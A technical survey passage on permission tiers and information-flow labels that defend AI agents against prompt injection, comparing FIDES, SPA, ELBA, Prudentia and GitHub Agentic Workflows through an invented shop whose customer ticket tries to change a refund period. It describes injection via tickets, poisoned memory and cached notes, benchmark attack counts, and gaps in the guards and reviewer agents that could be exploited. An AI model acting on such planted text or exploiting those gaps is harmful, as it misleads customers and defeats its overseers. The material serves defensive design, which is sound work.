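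Reviewing the shell calls left the success rate roughly unchanged, at 40.5% when the harness automatically approved unresolved calls and 43.2% when it rejected them. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that would have gone to a person, but review added roughly 85% more model calls per attempt. Even with an unreviewed shell, L3M trailed Claude Code, which solved 59.5% with all permission checks off. The team attributes the gap to not having tuned its harness yet.

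### The refund case under both designs

Suppose the agent has concluded from a customer's ticket that the refund window is now 45 days. In the Accountable Surface column below, the shop has built the missing gate and set the refund policy to `advisory`, and the guide keeps its two roles.

| What the agent tries | Accountable Surface | L3M |
|---|---|---|
| Write 45 days in the refund policy | Refused, because `advisory` lacks `modify` | Runs without review if the policy is in a folder the agent may write to |
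| Write 45 days in the support guide | Refused, because of the refund-terms role | Runs without review, and the harness can restore the old text |
| Give itself more authority | Refused, because the manifest is `prohibited` | Impossible, unless the grant includes an unrestricted shell |
| Tell the customer "45 days" | Not covered, because the manifest governs the repository | Runs without review if the tool uses only the network and a token names the help-desk host |

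L3M treats the policy and the guide alike because its tier depends on the tool used to write, not on the file. To protect the policy, the shop would have to keep it outside the agent's folders. The agent's edits go to its own branch, so a wrong figure would stay there until someone merged it. After a merge, restoring a saved copy of the whole file might also erase changes that another person had made in the meantime, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

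The message to the customer is the worst case for L3M, because the lowering rule exempts it from review even though nobody can recall it. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, and their gate asks a person before every R4 call. If the agent also sent money, *POLAR* (2026) would offer a finer grade, because it scores the calls of customer-service agents from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse gets its full weight, an action that someone can only compensate for has its weight reduced according to the expected loss, and an irreversible outside effect gets 0. With a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.3, a compensable payment would score 0.7. Waghmare and Sufi caution that having a refund function doesn't prove that an error's consequences are limited.

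### When permissions do not nest

Each level on the Accountable Surface ladder permits everything the level below it permits. Its seven actions can be combined in 128 ways, and the ladder has levels for seven of them. Many of the other combinations would be useless, but some would suit ordinary jobs. A research assistant needs the web but has no reason to edit the project's files, yet the lowest level with `network` also grants `modify` and `execute`. An agent that runs a program's tests should not be able to rewrite them, or it could make a failing program pass. But the lowest level with `execute` also grants `modify`.

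Eisenach and colleagues divide powers between agents using L3M's grants, which hold separate settings rather than one rank. A builder agent may write and compile source code but not run the result, while a runner agent may run the finished program but not change it or the source. If an attacker's text misleads the builder, the bad program still needs a separate hand-off before anything runs it, and if the text misleads the runner, the program stays the same. A single ranking would have to put one agent above the other and give the higher one both powers.

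Placing `execute` above `modify` makes sense, though, because anyone with an ordinary command line can rewrite a file. A bundle that granted `execute` without `modify` would not, on its own, stop the agent from changing files. L3M enforces that limit by giving the runner a read-only copy of the program and a single new folder for output. Without this confinement, the ladder describes the agent's powers more accurately than such a bundle would.

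The `audit` action in Structural Explainability doesn't fit its ladder. No default level grants `audit`, but a rule for a particular surface may add it. If one role allows `advisory` plus `audit` and another allows `drafting`, neither list contains the other, so neither is more restrictive. Their intersection still gives a usable list, containing `observe` and `propose`. On the ladder alone, intersecting two levels always gives the lower one.

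When sets of permissions aren't ranked in a single order, a change in authority may be neither a promotion nor a demotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats one set of permissions as no greater than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. A trading agent might move from trades of up to $10,000 with human approval to trades of up to $1,000 without it. The new limit is lower but the agent no longer needs approval, so Shajari would call the two sets incomparable. A system can still enforce an upper limit under this definition. L3M compares each setting in a new agent's grant with its parent's and refuses the request if any setting exceeds the parent's.

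Some ladders combine what an agent may do with who approves it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks the autonomy that an organisation allows. At level A2 the agent only makes suggestions, and at A3 it acts if a person approves the action, the agent can reverse it, or another safeguard limits the harm. A3 does not specify which files the agent may change. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses one scale for the actions available to the agent and another for human involvement, and treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. With two scales, the shop could let its agent edit the support guide freely but the refund policy only with finance's approval.

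Ordered tiers suit a single kind of permission in which each level includes the ones below it. In L3M, the right to create other agents runs from `off` through `drive`, which allows only temporary ones, to `persist`. For other permissions, a team could still use a one-word tier by naming the set of actions it needs, such as `test_runner` for observe and execute. Structural Explainability's draft doesn't yet allow this, because a role must use one of the published levels and the validator should report unrecognized names.

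## Tiers that follow data into the agent's context

A gate can use a permission bundle to determine whether an agent may edit the support guide, but not where the new text came from. Suppose one agent has just read a customer's ticket, another has just read a change that finance approved, and both ask to edit the guide. A gate that only compares each request with the guide's label must allow both edits or refuse both.

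*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that access control determines whether an agent may reach a resource, but not what happens to the information afterwards. The paper recommends adding information-flow control, in which the system labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached when a program copies or combines the data, and checks the label when the program acts.

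### Rules from the 1970s

Kenneth Biba set out integrity rules in a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation. In the strict version, every program and every file has an integrity level. A program may read only files at its own level or higher, and may write only to files at its own level or lower. Textbooks shorten this to "no read down, no write up". Under these rules, a trusted agent could never open a customer's ticket, because the ticket would have a lower level, so the agent could not do support work.

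Biba's low-water-mark variant drops the ban on reading down. The program may read anything, but its own level falls to the lowest level it has read so far:

`new level = min(current level, level of the item read)`

The program still may not write to anything above its own level, which is now lower. The agent can open the ticket, but from then on it has no more authority than the customer who wrote it.

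Bell and LaPadula's rules, which MITRE published in 1973, protect secrets and run in the opposite direction. A program may not read items above its clearance, and it may not write what it has read to a less secret place. An agent that has read the staff guide may not copy it to a public web page. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, join the two sets of rules into one test for any flow of data from a source to a destination:

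`secrecy(source) ≤ secrecy(destination)` and `integrity(destination) ≤ integrity(source)`

### How labels combine

The simplest scheme gives each item one of two integrity labels, trusted or untrusted, and one of two secrecy labels, public or secret. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, order them like this:

`trusted ⊑ untrusted` and `public ⊑ secret`

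The sign ⊑ means that data may flow from left to right. Trusted text may go into an untrusted file, and public text into a secret one, but not the reverse. This reverses Biba's order, so a label further to the right always brings more restrictions. Pairing the two orderings (taking their product) gives four labels. The examples come from the invented shop.

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The published refund policy | The staff support guide |
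| Untrusted | A product review on the website | A customer's ticket |

When a program mixes data, the result takes the more restrictive value on each side. The sign for this operation is ⊔, and its name is the join:

`(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)`

Combining data can only add restrictions, so a summary of the support guide and a product review is untrusted, because the reviewer may have influenced it, and secret, because it may repeat the guide.

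A secrecy label can also list everyone allowed to read an item. When items are combined, the new label keeps only the people on every list. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a text drawn from both. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written an item. These lists grow when data is combined, because anyone who influenced one part may have influenced the whole.

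### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these rules into a system called FIDES. A wrapper around each tool labels its result, either as a whole or field by field. With separate labels, an email's body can be untrusted while the mail server's timestamp stays trusted. The developer's instructions and the user's request start as trusted and public by default. A shop whose customers type directly to the agent would have to change the default for user requests, because those customers are strangers.

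The context also has a label, which is the join of the labels of every message in it. Costa and colleagues do not trace which messages shaped a particular output, so everything the model produces, including its tool calls, takes the context's label.

Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels on the call with the policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two policies. For a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, the call and all its arguments must be trusted. For a tool that sends information out, every recipient must be on the information's list of permitted readers. This second policy would not prevent a malicious email from making the agent send a message, but it would prevent the message from containing anything its recipients may not see.

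### The refund case, label by label

Suppose the shop's agent works this way, with nothing hidden from the model. The shop treats any write to its four files as consequential. For replies to customers, it checks only that the recipient is permitted to read the information in the reply.

| Step | Label of the item itself | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The shop instructs the agent to answer open tickets | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone |
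| The agent reads the ticket about 45 days | Untrusted, the customer and staff | Untrusted, the customer and staff |
| It reads the refund policy | Trusted, anyone | Untrusted, the customer and staff |
| It reads the support guide | Trusted, staff only | Untrusted, staff only |
| It asks to write "45 days" in the policy | Untrusted, staff only | Unchanged, because the gate refuses |

The integrity side of the last step is a short calculation:

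`trusted ⊔ untrusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted`

The write fails because it needs a trusted call. The gate does not have to understand the ticket or judge whether the ticket misled the model. It would also refuse the same edit to the support guide, which the agent may normally change. It would refuse even a spelling correction there, because the label records what the agent has read, not whether that reading affected a particular edit.

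The reply to the customer fails too, even if it says "30 days", because the agent has read a staff-only guide and the customer is no longer a permitted reader of anything it writes. If the agent had not opened the guide, the reply would pass, but so would "Your refund period is 45 days", because that sentence reveals nothing secret. The shop could prevent such a false promise by classifying replies as consequential, but then an agent that had read a ticket could never answer it.

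If, a month later, finance approves 45 days, the agent can start with an empty context, read the new policy and correct the support guide. Everything it has read is trusted, so the write succeeds. This result depends on the ticket and the policy being labeled correctly. GitHub, for example, computes such labels from who wrote and approved an item.

### Hiding untrusted text from the model

FIDES can also keep the context's label from changing. When a tool returns something more restricted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can put that name in a later tool call, and FIDES fills in the contents when the call runs. Costa and colleagues adapted this from Simon Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern. For example, if a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model doesn't need to read them. The messaging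 tool can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

When a task requires reading the hidden text, a second LLM with no tools can read it in isolation and put its answer in another variable. FIDES can force that answer into a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Costa and colleagues include the answer's form in its label, because a yes or no carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction. A policy may therefore accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse an untrusted paragraph. For example, the agent can find out whether an email contains a meeting request by looking only at a yes or no, while the isolated LLM extracts the date and participants for the calendar tool.

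The shop's agent could ask the isolated LLM to sort the ticket into "refund period", "delivery" or "other", look at that one answer, read the refund policy and reply "30 days". The customer's figure would never reach the model that writes the reply. A hostile ticket could still lead the isolated LLM to choose the wrong category, and the customer would then receive an answer about delivery. The shop would also have to check the arguments of every write to the policy, because otherwise a trusted call could copy the hidden ticket into the file. Costa and colleagues did not check tool arguments this way in their experiments. Omitting the check suits forwarding an email but would be too loose for the refund policy.

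FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where attackers plant instructions in the data. The model was GPT-4o. Without label checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the planted instructions and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks on, neither carried out any. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The checks therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables mainly help the agent get more work done while the checks are on.

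The team gave an untrusted label to every data field that the benchmark's attacks use. The result of zero shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own files would have no list of the fields that attacks will use. The secrecy guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something from its choices.

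### Labels that last from one request to the next

Girrens and Wang consider an agent that keeps memory between conversations. On Monday a user asks it to fetch an invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The attacker doesn't need a hidden instruction, because the agent can follow the correct plan and still send the money to the wrong account. If the label on the invoice data were lost when Monday's conversation ended, nothing would mark the account number as untrusted on Tuesday.

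Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label and a description of what the result is and why the agent fetched it. The model that plans Tuesday's work sees the description but not the invoice. When the plan retrieves the stored value, the original label comes back with it. If an employee in the shop said on Tuesday, "Make the change from yesterday's ticket," the 45 days would come back labelled untrusted, and SPA would reject the plan. This works outside SPA only if the other system also recognises the label.

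SPA also checks earlier than FIDES. Before any tool runs, the model writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step. A checker then computes the label that each value in the plan will have. Every tool has a maximum secrecy and a minimum integrity for its inputs, and a default label for its output. For example, text from a web search might always be labelled untrusted. If a step breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan without running any of it. The model gets no second try, which prevents an attacker from using error messages to steer it towards a plan that passes.

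The checker follows decisions as well as data. Every step inside an "if" takes on the condition's label. A plan that reads "if the ticket mentions refunds, update the support guide" would fail the check even if the new wording came from the trusted policy, because an untrusted ticket would determine whether the update happens.

Girrens and Wang ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo against SPA with GPT-5.4-nano. Without label checks, four attacks (0.4%) succeeded, all in banking. With the checks, none did. When they split the benchmark's tasks into conversations of several requests, the checks lowered the success rate from 0.3% to 0.2%, and in two of the remaining successes SPA had already rejected the plan. Planning before reading had stopped nearly every attack, which left the labels almost none to stop. But these attacks mostly test planted instructions, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that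 they hardly test delayed tricks like the invoice, so the results provide little evidence about the threat that SPA's stored labels address.

Although stored values were hidden, when an earlier request had stored something useful, later plans still retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks on and 95.4% with them off. An optional mode also hides the descriptions of installed tools, because an attacker might have written them. In that mode, the model planned without the descriptions and SPA then had to match its plan to real tools, which failed in about three quarters of runs.

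### Subagents that lose authority

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which an agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler can check what effects a program may have. ELBA runs a program only if it passes the compiler's check. To control information flow, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that follows the low-water-mark idea. Each running program has a current label that changes with what it reads. After a program fetches a page from an outside website, its integrity drops to that of the website, and LIO stops it with an error if it then tries to write somewhere that requires higher integrity.

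An agent in ELBA can start a subagent in a separate compartment. When the subagent reads untrusted data, only its own label changes. It returns its result in a sealed wrapper, which the main agent can pass to another tool without opening. Unlike the isolated LLM in Willison's pattern, ELBA's subagent has tools, but it loses the authority to use some of them once it has read untrusted data. A subagent in the shop could read a ticket and draft a reply, but LIO would block it from editing the refund policy. The main agent, which had not opened the ticket, could still correct the support guide. As in L3M, a subagent never gets looser limits than its parent.

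Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the Slack part of AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. All four models resisted all 105 attacks even without label checks, so the ordinary benchmark could not show whether the checks mattered. The team therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received text containing a planted instruction, they replaced its whole prompt with that text, so that it acted as the attacker's agent. Over seven rounds, ELBA's checks blocked all 735 attacks for every model. Without them, 114 to 310 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. This is better evidence for labels than the other two evaluations give because the result did not depend on the model's own resistance, but it covers only one small set of tasks.

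### When everything becomes untrusted

Critics object that labels only become more restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. If a model's output takes the labels of all its inputs, every item eventually carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one item from another.

In the shop, reading one ticket makes the agent's context untrusted. The shop could let the agent keep editing the support guide by lowering the guide's label to untrusted. But any agent that later read the guide would also become untrusted, and could not write to the refund policy, the catalogue or the rules file. If the shop keeps the guide trusted, an agent that has read a ticket cannot edit it.

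All three systems lost work when the team switched the checks on. The figures below come from runs without attacks.

| System | Tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo, average of four environments | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | The same | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | AgentDojo, single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
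| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | The same tasks as conversations | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| ELBA, four models | Slack tasks | 14 to 18 of 21 | 8 to 10 of 21 |

The rows do not rank the systems, because the models and sets of tasks differ, but within each row protection reduced the number of tasks finished. Checks alone cut that number in half. Hidden variables recovered some of the loss, but FIDES with checks still finished far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, partly because GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the isolated LLM. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without checks came within 6.3 percentage points of the unprotected agent.

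Agents appear to finish fewer tasks when the whole plan is fixed in advance than when a subagent's authority is lowered. Zhou and colleagues also ran CaMeL, an earlier system that commits to its plan before it reads any data. With its policies on, CaMeL finished 4 to 6 of the 21 Slack tasks, while ELBA finished 8 to 10. ELBA took about three times as long because its agents call the model again as new data comes in.

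Better engineering will not remove all of the loss. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and do what it says, which integrity rules are meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that the agent had to choose its actions based on the data in 43.8% of the banking tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks. Under these rules, an agent that answers refund questions from a fixed policy would lose little, while one that pays whatever invoices arrive could do almost nothing.

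### Ways to limit the growth

Labeling individual fields helps when part of an item is reliable. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the trusted amounts and dates and hid the subject lines, which the other party could have written. The model noticed a large amount and changed the password without reading anything untrusted. In the shop, the order number that the help-desk software adds to each ticket could stay trusted even though the customer's message is not.

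Another approach is to work out which inputs affected an output. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a response, regenerates the response from those messages alone, and gives the new response only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing or altering an input and measuring how much the agent's actions change, but lists this as an open research problem.

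An agent can also take the restrictions into account when planning if it knows about them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability to FIDES and calls the result Prudentia. The tool descriptions tell the model which calls need a trusted context. Before the model opens a hidden variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

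Kolluri and colleagues also dispute the way in which others measure the cost. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that never asks for help with an unprotected one that acts freely, although many deployed agents ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without any human approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks finished without human approval |
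|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels, asking only when a check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark's completed tasks, compared with about 37 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, Prudentia blocked every attack without any approvals. However, the users in WASP ask only for a comment or an upvote, so the agent never has to act on what a page contains.

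In this comparison, labels mean fewer interruptions for a company that already asks a person to approve each action, but less finished work for one that lets its agents act freely. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, but their study did not include real users, and users of Claude Code approve nearly every request.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the data itself. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted context. If the user endorses the email, the agent can finish all ten tasks after one interruption, instead of asking the user to approve ten separate calls. They chose not to offer a similar general permission to disclose a secret, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it and when.

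Endorsement would suit an email in which finance lists corrections to the support guide. Endorsing the customer's ticket would be dangerous, because an employee who did so to save time would make "45 days" as trusted as the refund policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends endorsing data only for a defined purpose. The paper adds that a verified signature on a document might justify a less restrictive label, but should not automatically make the document trusted.

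## Tiers computed from who wrote and approved the content

FIDES and SPA protect an agent only if someone has labelled each source of data correctly, and endorsing items one by one takes up people's time. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a released product that runs AI agents on software projects, takes most of its integrity labels from records GitHub already keeps: which account wrote a comment, how that account is connected to the project, and whether the people who run the project accepted the contribution. Software computes the tier from these records, not from the item's text, so a customer can't raise a ticket's tier by typing "approved" into it.

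To use GitHub Agentic Workflows, a team describes a job in ordinary language in a Markdown file, for example "sort the new bug reports every morning". A compiler converts the file into a job for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated tasks, where a coding agent carries it out. GitHub opened a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the general release to 28 October and notes that GitHub has not disclosed adoption figures since. The integrity rules below are those GitHub documented between May and July 2026.

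On GitHub, an issue is a discussion thread where someone reports a problem or makes a request. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, and merging it adds the change to the shared version. Maintainers are the people who run the project.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from the company's research group, explains why the label depends on a comment's author rather than its wording. Most agents give a stranger's comment the same weight as a maintainer's. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases catches some attacks, but attackers rephrase, split an instruction across several fields or surround it with harmless text, and maintainers have to keep deciding how strict the filter should be. Rewording does not affect a label based on the author, because it does not change who posted the comment.

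### Five levels and a minimum

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and any change already in the default branch, whoever wrote it |
| `approved` | Items by the project's owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch inside a public repository; everything in a private repository; recognised bots |
| `unapproved` | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
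| `none` | Items by accounts with no earlier connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Items by accounts on a blocklist |

Pull requests from a branch in a public repository rank higher than those from a fork because only people with write access can create a branch in the repository. The `unapproved` level gives weaker assurance than its position suggests because it includes first-time contributors, whose work nobody on the project has yet accepted.

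The person who writes the workflow sets the minimum integrity in the file's frontmatter:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: "shop/*"
    min-integrity: approved
```

With this setting, the agent receives only `approved` and `merged` items. The minimum can be any of the first four levels. It can't be `blocked`, because the system always withholds blocked items, even at `min-integrity: none`. The `allowed-repos` line limits which repositories the agent may read. Neither line can give the agent access that its credentials lack.

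If a public repository's workflow sets no minimum, GitHub applies `approved`. Private repositories have no default minimum, and adding `approved` by hand would change little because every item in a private repository already counts as `approved`. Only `merged` would remove ordinary comments there.

That rule is reasonable when only staff can post in the private repository. But if the online shop's help-desk software copied each customer's message into a private repository as an issue, the ticket asking for 45 days would have the same level as a comment from the finance manager.

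### How the system decides an item's level

The system begins with a base level, computed from the author's connection to the project, whether a maintainer merged the item and whether the repository is private. It then goes down a list of five rules and applies the first that matches:

```
1. author is in blocked-users        → blocked
2. item has a refusal label          → none
3. author is in trusted-users        → max(base, approved)
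4. item has an approval label        → max(base, approved)
5. otherwise                         → base
```

The labels in rules 2 and 4 are the tags people attach to issues and pull requests on GitHub. A team chooses which tags count as approval or refusal. The `max` in rules 3 and 4 takes the higher of two levels, so these rules can raise an item's level but never lower it.

Suppose the shop keeps its refund policy in a public repository, where customers raise tickets as issues, and its staff guide in a private one. Its workflow has a minimum of `approved`. The shop trusts an outside translator's account and uses `agent-approved` as its approval label and `finance-only` as its refusal label. The four items below are invented.

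| Item | Base level | Rule that decides | Final level | Does the agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new customer's ticket asking for 45 days | `none` | 5, no other rule matches | `none` | No |
| A customer's report of a broken link, which a support employee has tagged `agent-approved` | `none` | 4: max(`none`, `approved`) | `approved` | Yes |
| The translator's question about the refund wording, which finance has tagged `finance-only` | `unapproved` | 2, before rule 3 can raise it | `none` | No |
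| Finance's merged pull request setting the period at 30 days, also tagged `agent-approved` | `merged` | 4: max(`merged`, `approved`) | `merged` | Yes |

If the translator's account were also on the blocklist, rule 1 would apply and no tag could restore the question. If finance approves the 45-day figure a month later, its merged change will reach the agent at the highest level, although the same figure had the level `none` in the customer's ticket.

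The level comes from the account that posts the text, even if someone else wrote it. If an employee pastes the customer's message into a comment, the whole comment becomes `approved`, including "Please update it everywhere." FIDES and SPA keep labels on copied data, which would show the customer's influence, but GitHub doesn't record what the employee copied.

Maintainers can endorse content with emoji reactions as well as approval labels, if their team turns on this option, which is off by default. A thumbs-up or heart then raises an issue or comment to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to `none`. Anyone can react to a public issue, so by default the system counts only reactions from accounts at `approved` or higher. If one maintainer endorses an item and another disapproves, the disapproval takes precedence.

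The documentation doesn't cover how reactions and refusal labels interact. GitHub's five rules omit reactions, and the order GitHub Next gives for reactions omits refusal labels. A team that relies on both would have to test whether a thumbs-up can restore an issue tagged `finance-only`.

Rule 4 also doesn't check who added the label. One of GitHub Next's examples treats the label `triaged` as approval, but sorting agents commonly add such labels after reading text from strangers. If a hostile ticket led the shop's sorting agent to label it `triaged`, the ticket would become `approved` for every other agent that accepts that label. The shop should therefore reserve its approval label for people.

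A company can manage all four lists centrally, through variables that apply to one repository or to the whole organisation. The system adds the central entries to those in each workflow. If a workflow blocks `spam-bot` and the central list blocks `old-bot`, the workflow blocks both. A security team can block a stolen account everywhere without editing any workflows. A mistake in the central list of trusted users spreads just as widely, and a workflow's author can't remove a central entry by leaving it out of the workflow's own list.

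### Removing items before the model sees them

When the agent asks for the open issues, the request goes to a gateway, a program that runs in its own container (an isolated environment on the machine). The gateway fetches the issues, computes the level of each one, and passes on only those that meet the minimum.

The agent works from the shorter list it receives, which can produce wrong answers when the task is to describe everything in the repository. For example, an agent with a minimum of `approved` that counts refund complaints would miss almost all of them, because customers wrote them. The gateway logs the author, the tool call and the reason for each deleted item. GitHub Next suggests starting at `approved`, reading the log and then adjusting the minimum.

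Many workflows also run ordinary scripts before the agent starts, for example to collect last week's issues into a file. A second filter covers these scripts' calls to GitHub's command-line tool. It applies the minimum and the repository limits but not the four lists, because the system reads the lists only after this filter has started. A collaborator's issue tagged `finance-only` would therefore pass, since its base level is `approved`, and could reach the agent in the file. The filter would block the customer's broken-link report despite its approval tag.

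The issue that triggers a run may be handled differently. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a step that cleans the issue's title and text before passing them to the agent. It disables mentions of other users, converts HTML tags into harmless text and removes links to unlisted sites, regardless of who wrote the issue. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, instead says the integrity check acts before the system assembles any context. The two descriptions don't make clear whether a stranger's issue that starts a run also has to meet the minimum.

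Notes from an earlier run could bring in the same text. Agents can keep a cache of files that later runs reuse, and the shop's sorting agent might write "refund period is 45 days" there after reading the ticket. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, therefore divides the cache into one branch for each of the four configurable levels, and each branch holds only data written by runs at that level. The specification calls the danger a Bell–LaPadula violation, but the rule against low-integrity writers supplying high-integrity readers is Biba's.

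Each cache's name also includes a short code computed from the workflow's integrity settings. When a team changes its minimum integrity level, trusted accounts or blocked accounts, the code changes, which separates new notes from those made under the old settings. GitHub doesn't list approval and refusal labels among the settings for this code, so notes based on an issue would probably survive a later decision to refuse its label.

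### Guards and the monitor

GitHub Next splits checking between two components. A guard contains the rules specific to GitHub, for example that a collaborator's comment is `approved`. It applies these rules to tag each result, with tags such as `approved:myorg/web-app`. The reference monitor then compares the tags without any information about what they mean.

The method is decentralized information flow control (DIFC), a relative of the scheme in FIDES. Every item and every agent has one set of secrecy tags and one set of integrity tags. An agent may read an item if

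`secrecy(item) ⊆ secrecy(agent)` and `integrity(item) ⊇ minimum integrity(agent)`

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, and ⊇ means the reverse. The agent must have every secrecy tag on the item, and the item must have every integrity tag that the agent requires.

GitHub Next doesn't spell out how the ladder of levels becomes sets, but one simple way is to give each item a tag for its own level and for every level below. An agent with a minimum of `approved` then requires {`approved`, `unapproved`, `none`}. The two ends of the ladder compare like this:

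`{merged, approved, unapproved, none} ⊇ {approved, unapproved, none}`, so the agent may read the merged policy.

`{none} ⊉ {approved, unapproved, none}`, so the monitor withholds the ticket.

For writing, both comparisons turn round:

`secrecy(destination) ⊇ secrecy(agent)` and `integrity(destination) ⊆ integrity(agent)`

These are Bell and LaPadula's and Biba's write rules, applied to sets of tags.

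GitHub's minimum stays fixed for the whole run, unlike the context's label in FIDES, so reading one ticket can't make the rest of the run untrusted. A fixed minimum is closer to Biba's strict ban on reading down. But an agent with a minimum of `approved` can't read an ordinary customer's ticket until an employee endorses it.

The split makes the system easier to extend. To cover Jira, a program for tracking work, GitHub would need a new guard to label Jira's data, but the monitor could stay the same. A small monitor that only compares sets is also easier to check for mistakes. The guard makes the difficult judgements, and if it mistakenly tagged a stranger's comment `approved`, the monitor would let the comment through.

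### What the agent may write

`min-integrity` limits only what the agent reads. A separate mechanism, safe outputs, limits what it can change on GitHub. The agent has read-only permission, so it can only request changes, such as posting a comment or editing a file in the repository.

Suppose the shop's agent needs to reply to a ticket. It calls a tool named `add_comment`, and the safe-outputs server records the request in a file instead of posting the comment. After the agent finishes, a separate job checks the recorded requests. If they pass, another job with permission to post comments carries them out. The agent never holds that job's credentials, so even an agent under an attacker's control would need another weakness to write to GitHub outside this process.

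The workflow's author limits these requests. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a post on the product's security design, describes limits on the type of change, such as allowing comments but not pull requests, and on the number, such as three pull requests per run. The system also removes unwanted content, including links and passwords, from the text. When a request acts on an existing issue, the agent can choose the issue only if the author has explicitly allowed any target. Otherwise, the job uses the issue that started the run or an issue number the author fixed in advance.

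The examining job relies partly on a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the workflow's scope. If it finds a threat, the run ends before anything reaches GitHub. This agent has no write permission, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the first, so it may share some of the first agent's weaknesses. Teams can add conventional scanning programs or, as Rojas reports, require a person to review the requests before any job that writes can start.

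GitHub's guide matches the content a workflow may read to the changes it may make. Workflows that change code should accept only `approved` or `merged` content. Sorting workflows can read content down to `unapproved` because their authors limit them to labels and comments. Workflows that look for spam can read everything but should make no direct changes.

The shop could follow this advice by running two workflows:

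| Workflow | Minimum | Permitted outputs | Effect of the 45-day ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket desk | `none` | One label and one comment on the ticket | The agent reads the ticket and can reply but can't propose a change to any file |
| Document editor | `approved` | One pull request | The agent never receives the ticket |

The ticket desk reads everything and still posts replies, which is looser than GitHub recommends. GitHub's example sorting agent, Repo Assist, uses a minimum of `unapproved`. GitHub claims that the agent sees all incoming content, "so nothing is silently ignored", but according to GitHub's own table, that minimum removes issues from accounts with no earlier connection to the project. Those accounts would include most of the shop's customers, so the stricter setting wouldn't suit a shop.

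With the minimum at `none`, the agent might be misled into replying "Your refund period is now 45 days." That reply has the permitted form, goes to the permitted issue and contains no secret. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce text that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. The shop could also have an employee approve every reply that mentions a refund period.

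The document editor could still mistakenly include the refund policy in a pull request meant for the support guide. The agent's minimum integrity doesn't distinguish between the two files, because it applies to the text the agent reads and not the files it changes. A person would have to notice the mistake before merging. GitHub computes an integrity label for each item, but the permission to change things belongs to the workflow and not to the document.

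### Limits that GitHub acknowledges

Every level depends on the project maintainers' accounts. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and fills the repository with malicious comments, the guard will label them `approved`. GitHub Next points out that the firewall, the agent's isolated environment and safe outputs would still limit the damage. GitHub's descriptions of the design include no attack tests like those of FIDES, SPA and ELBA, so it is unknown how often integrity filtering stops an attack that the other defences would have missed.

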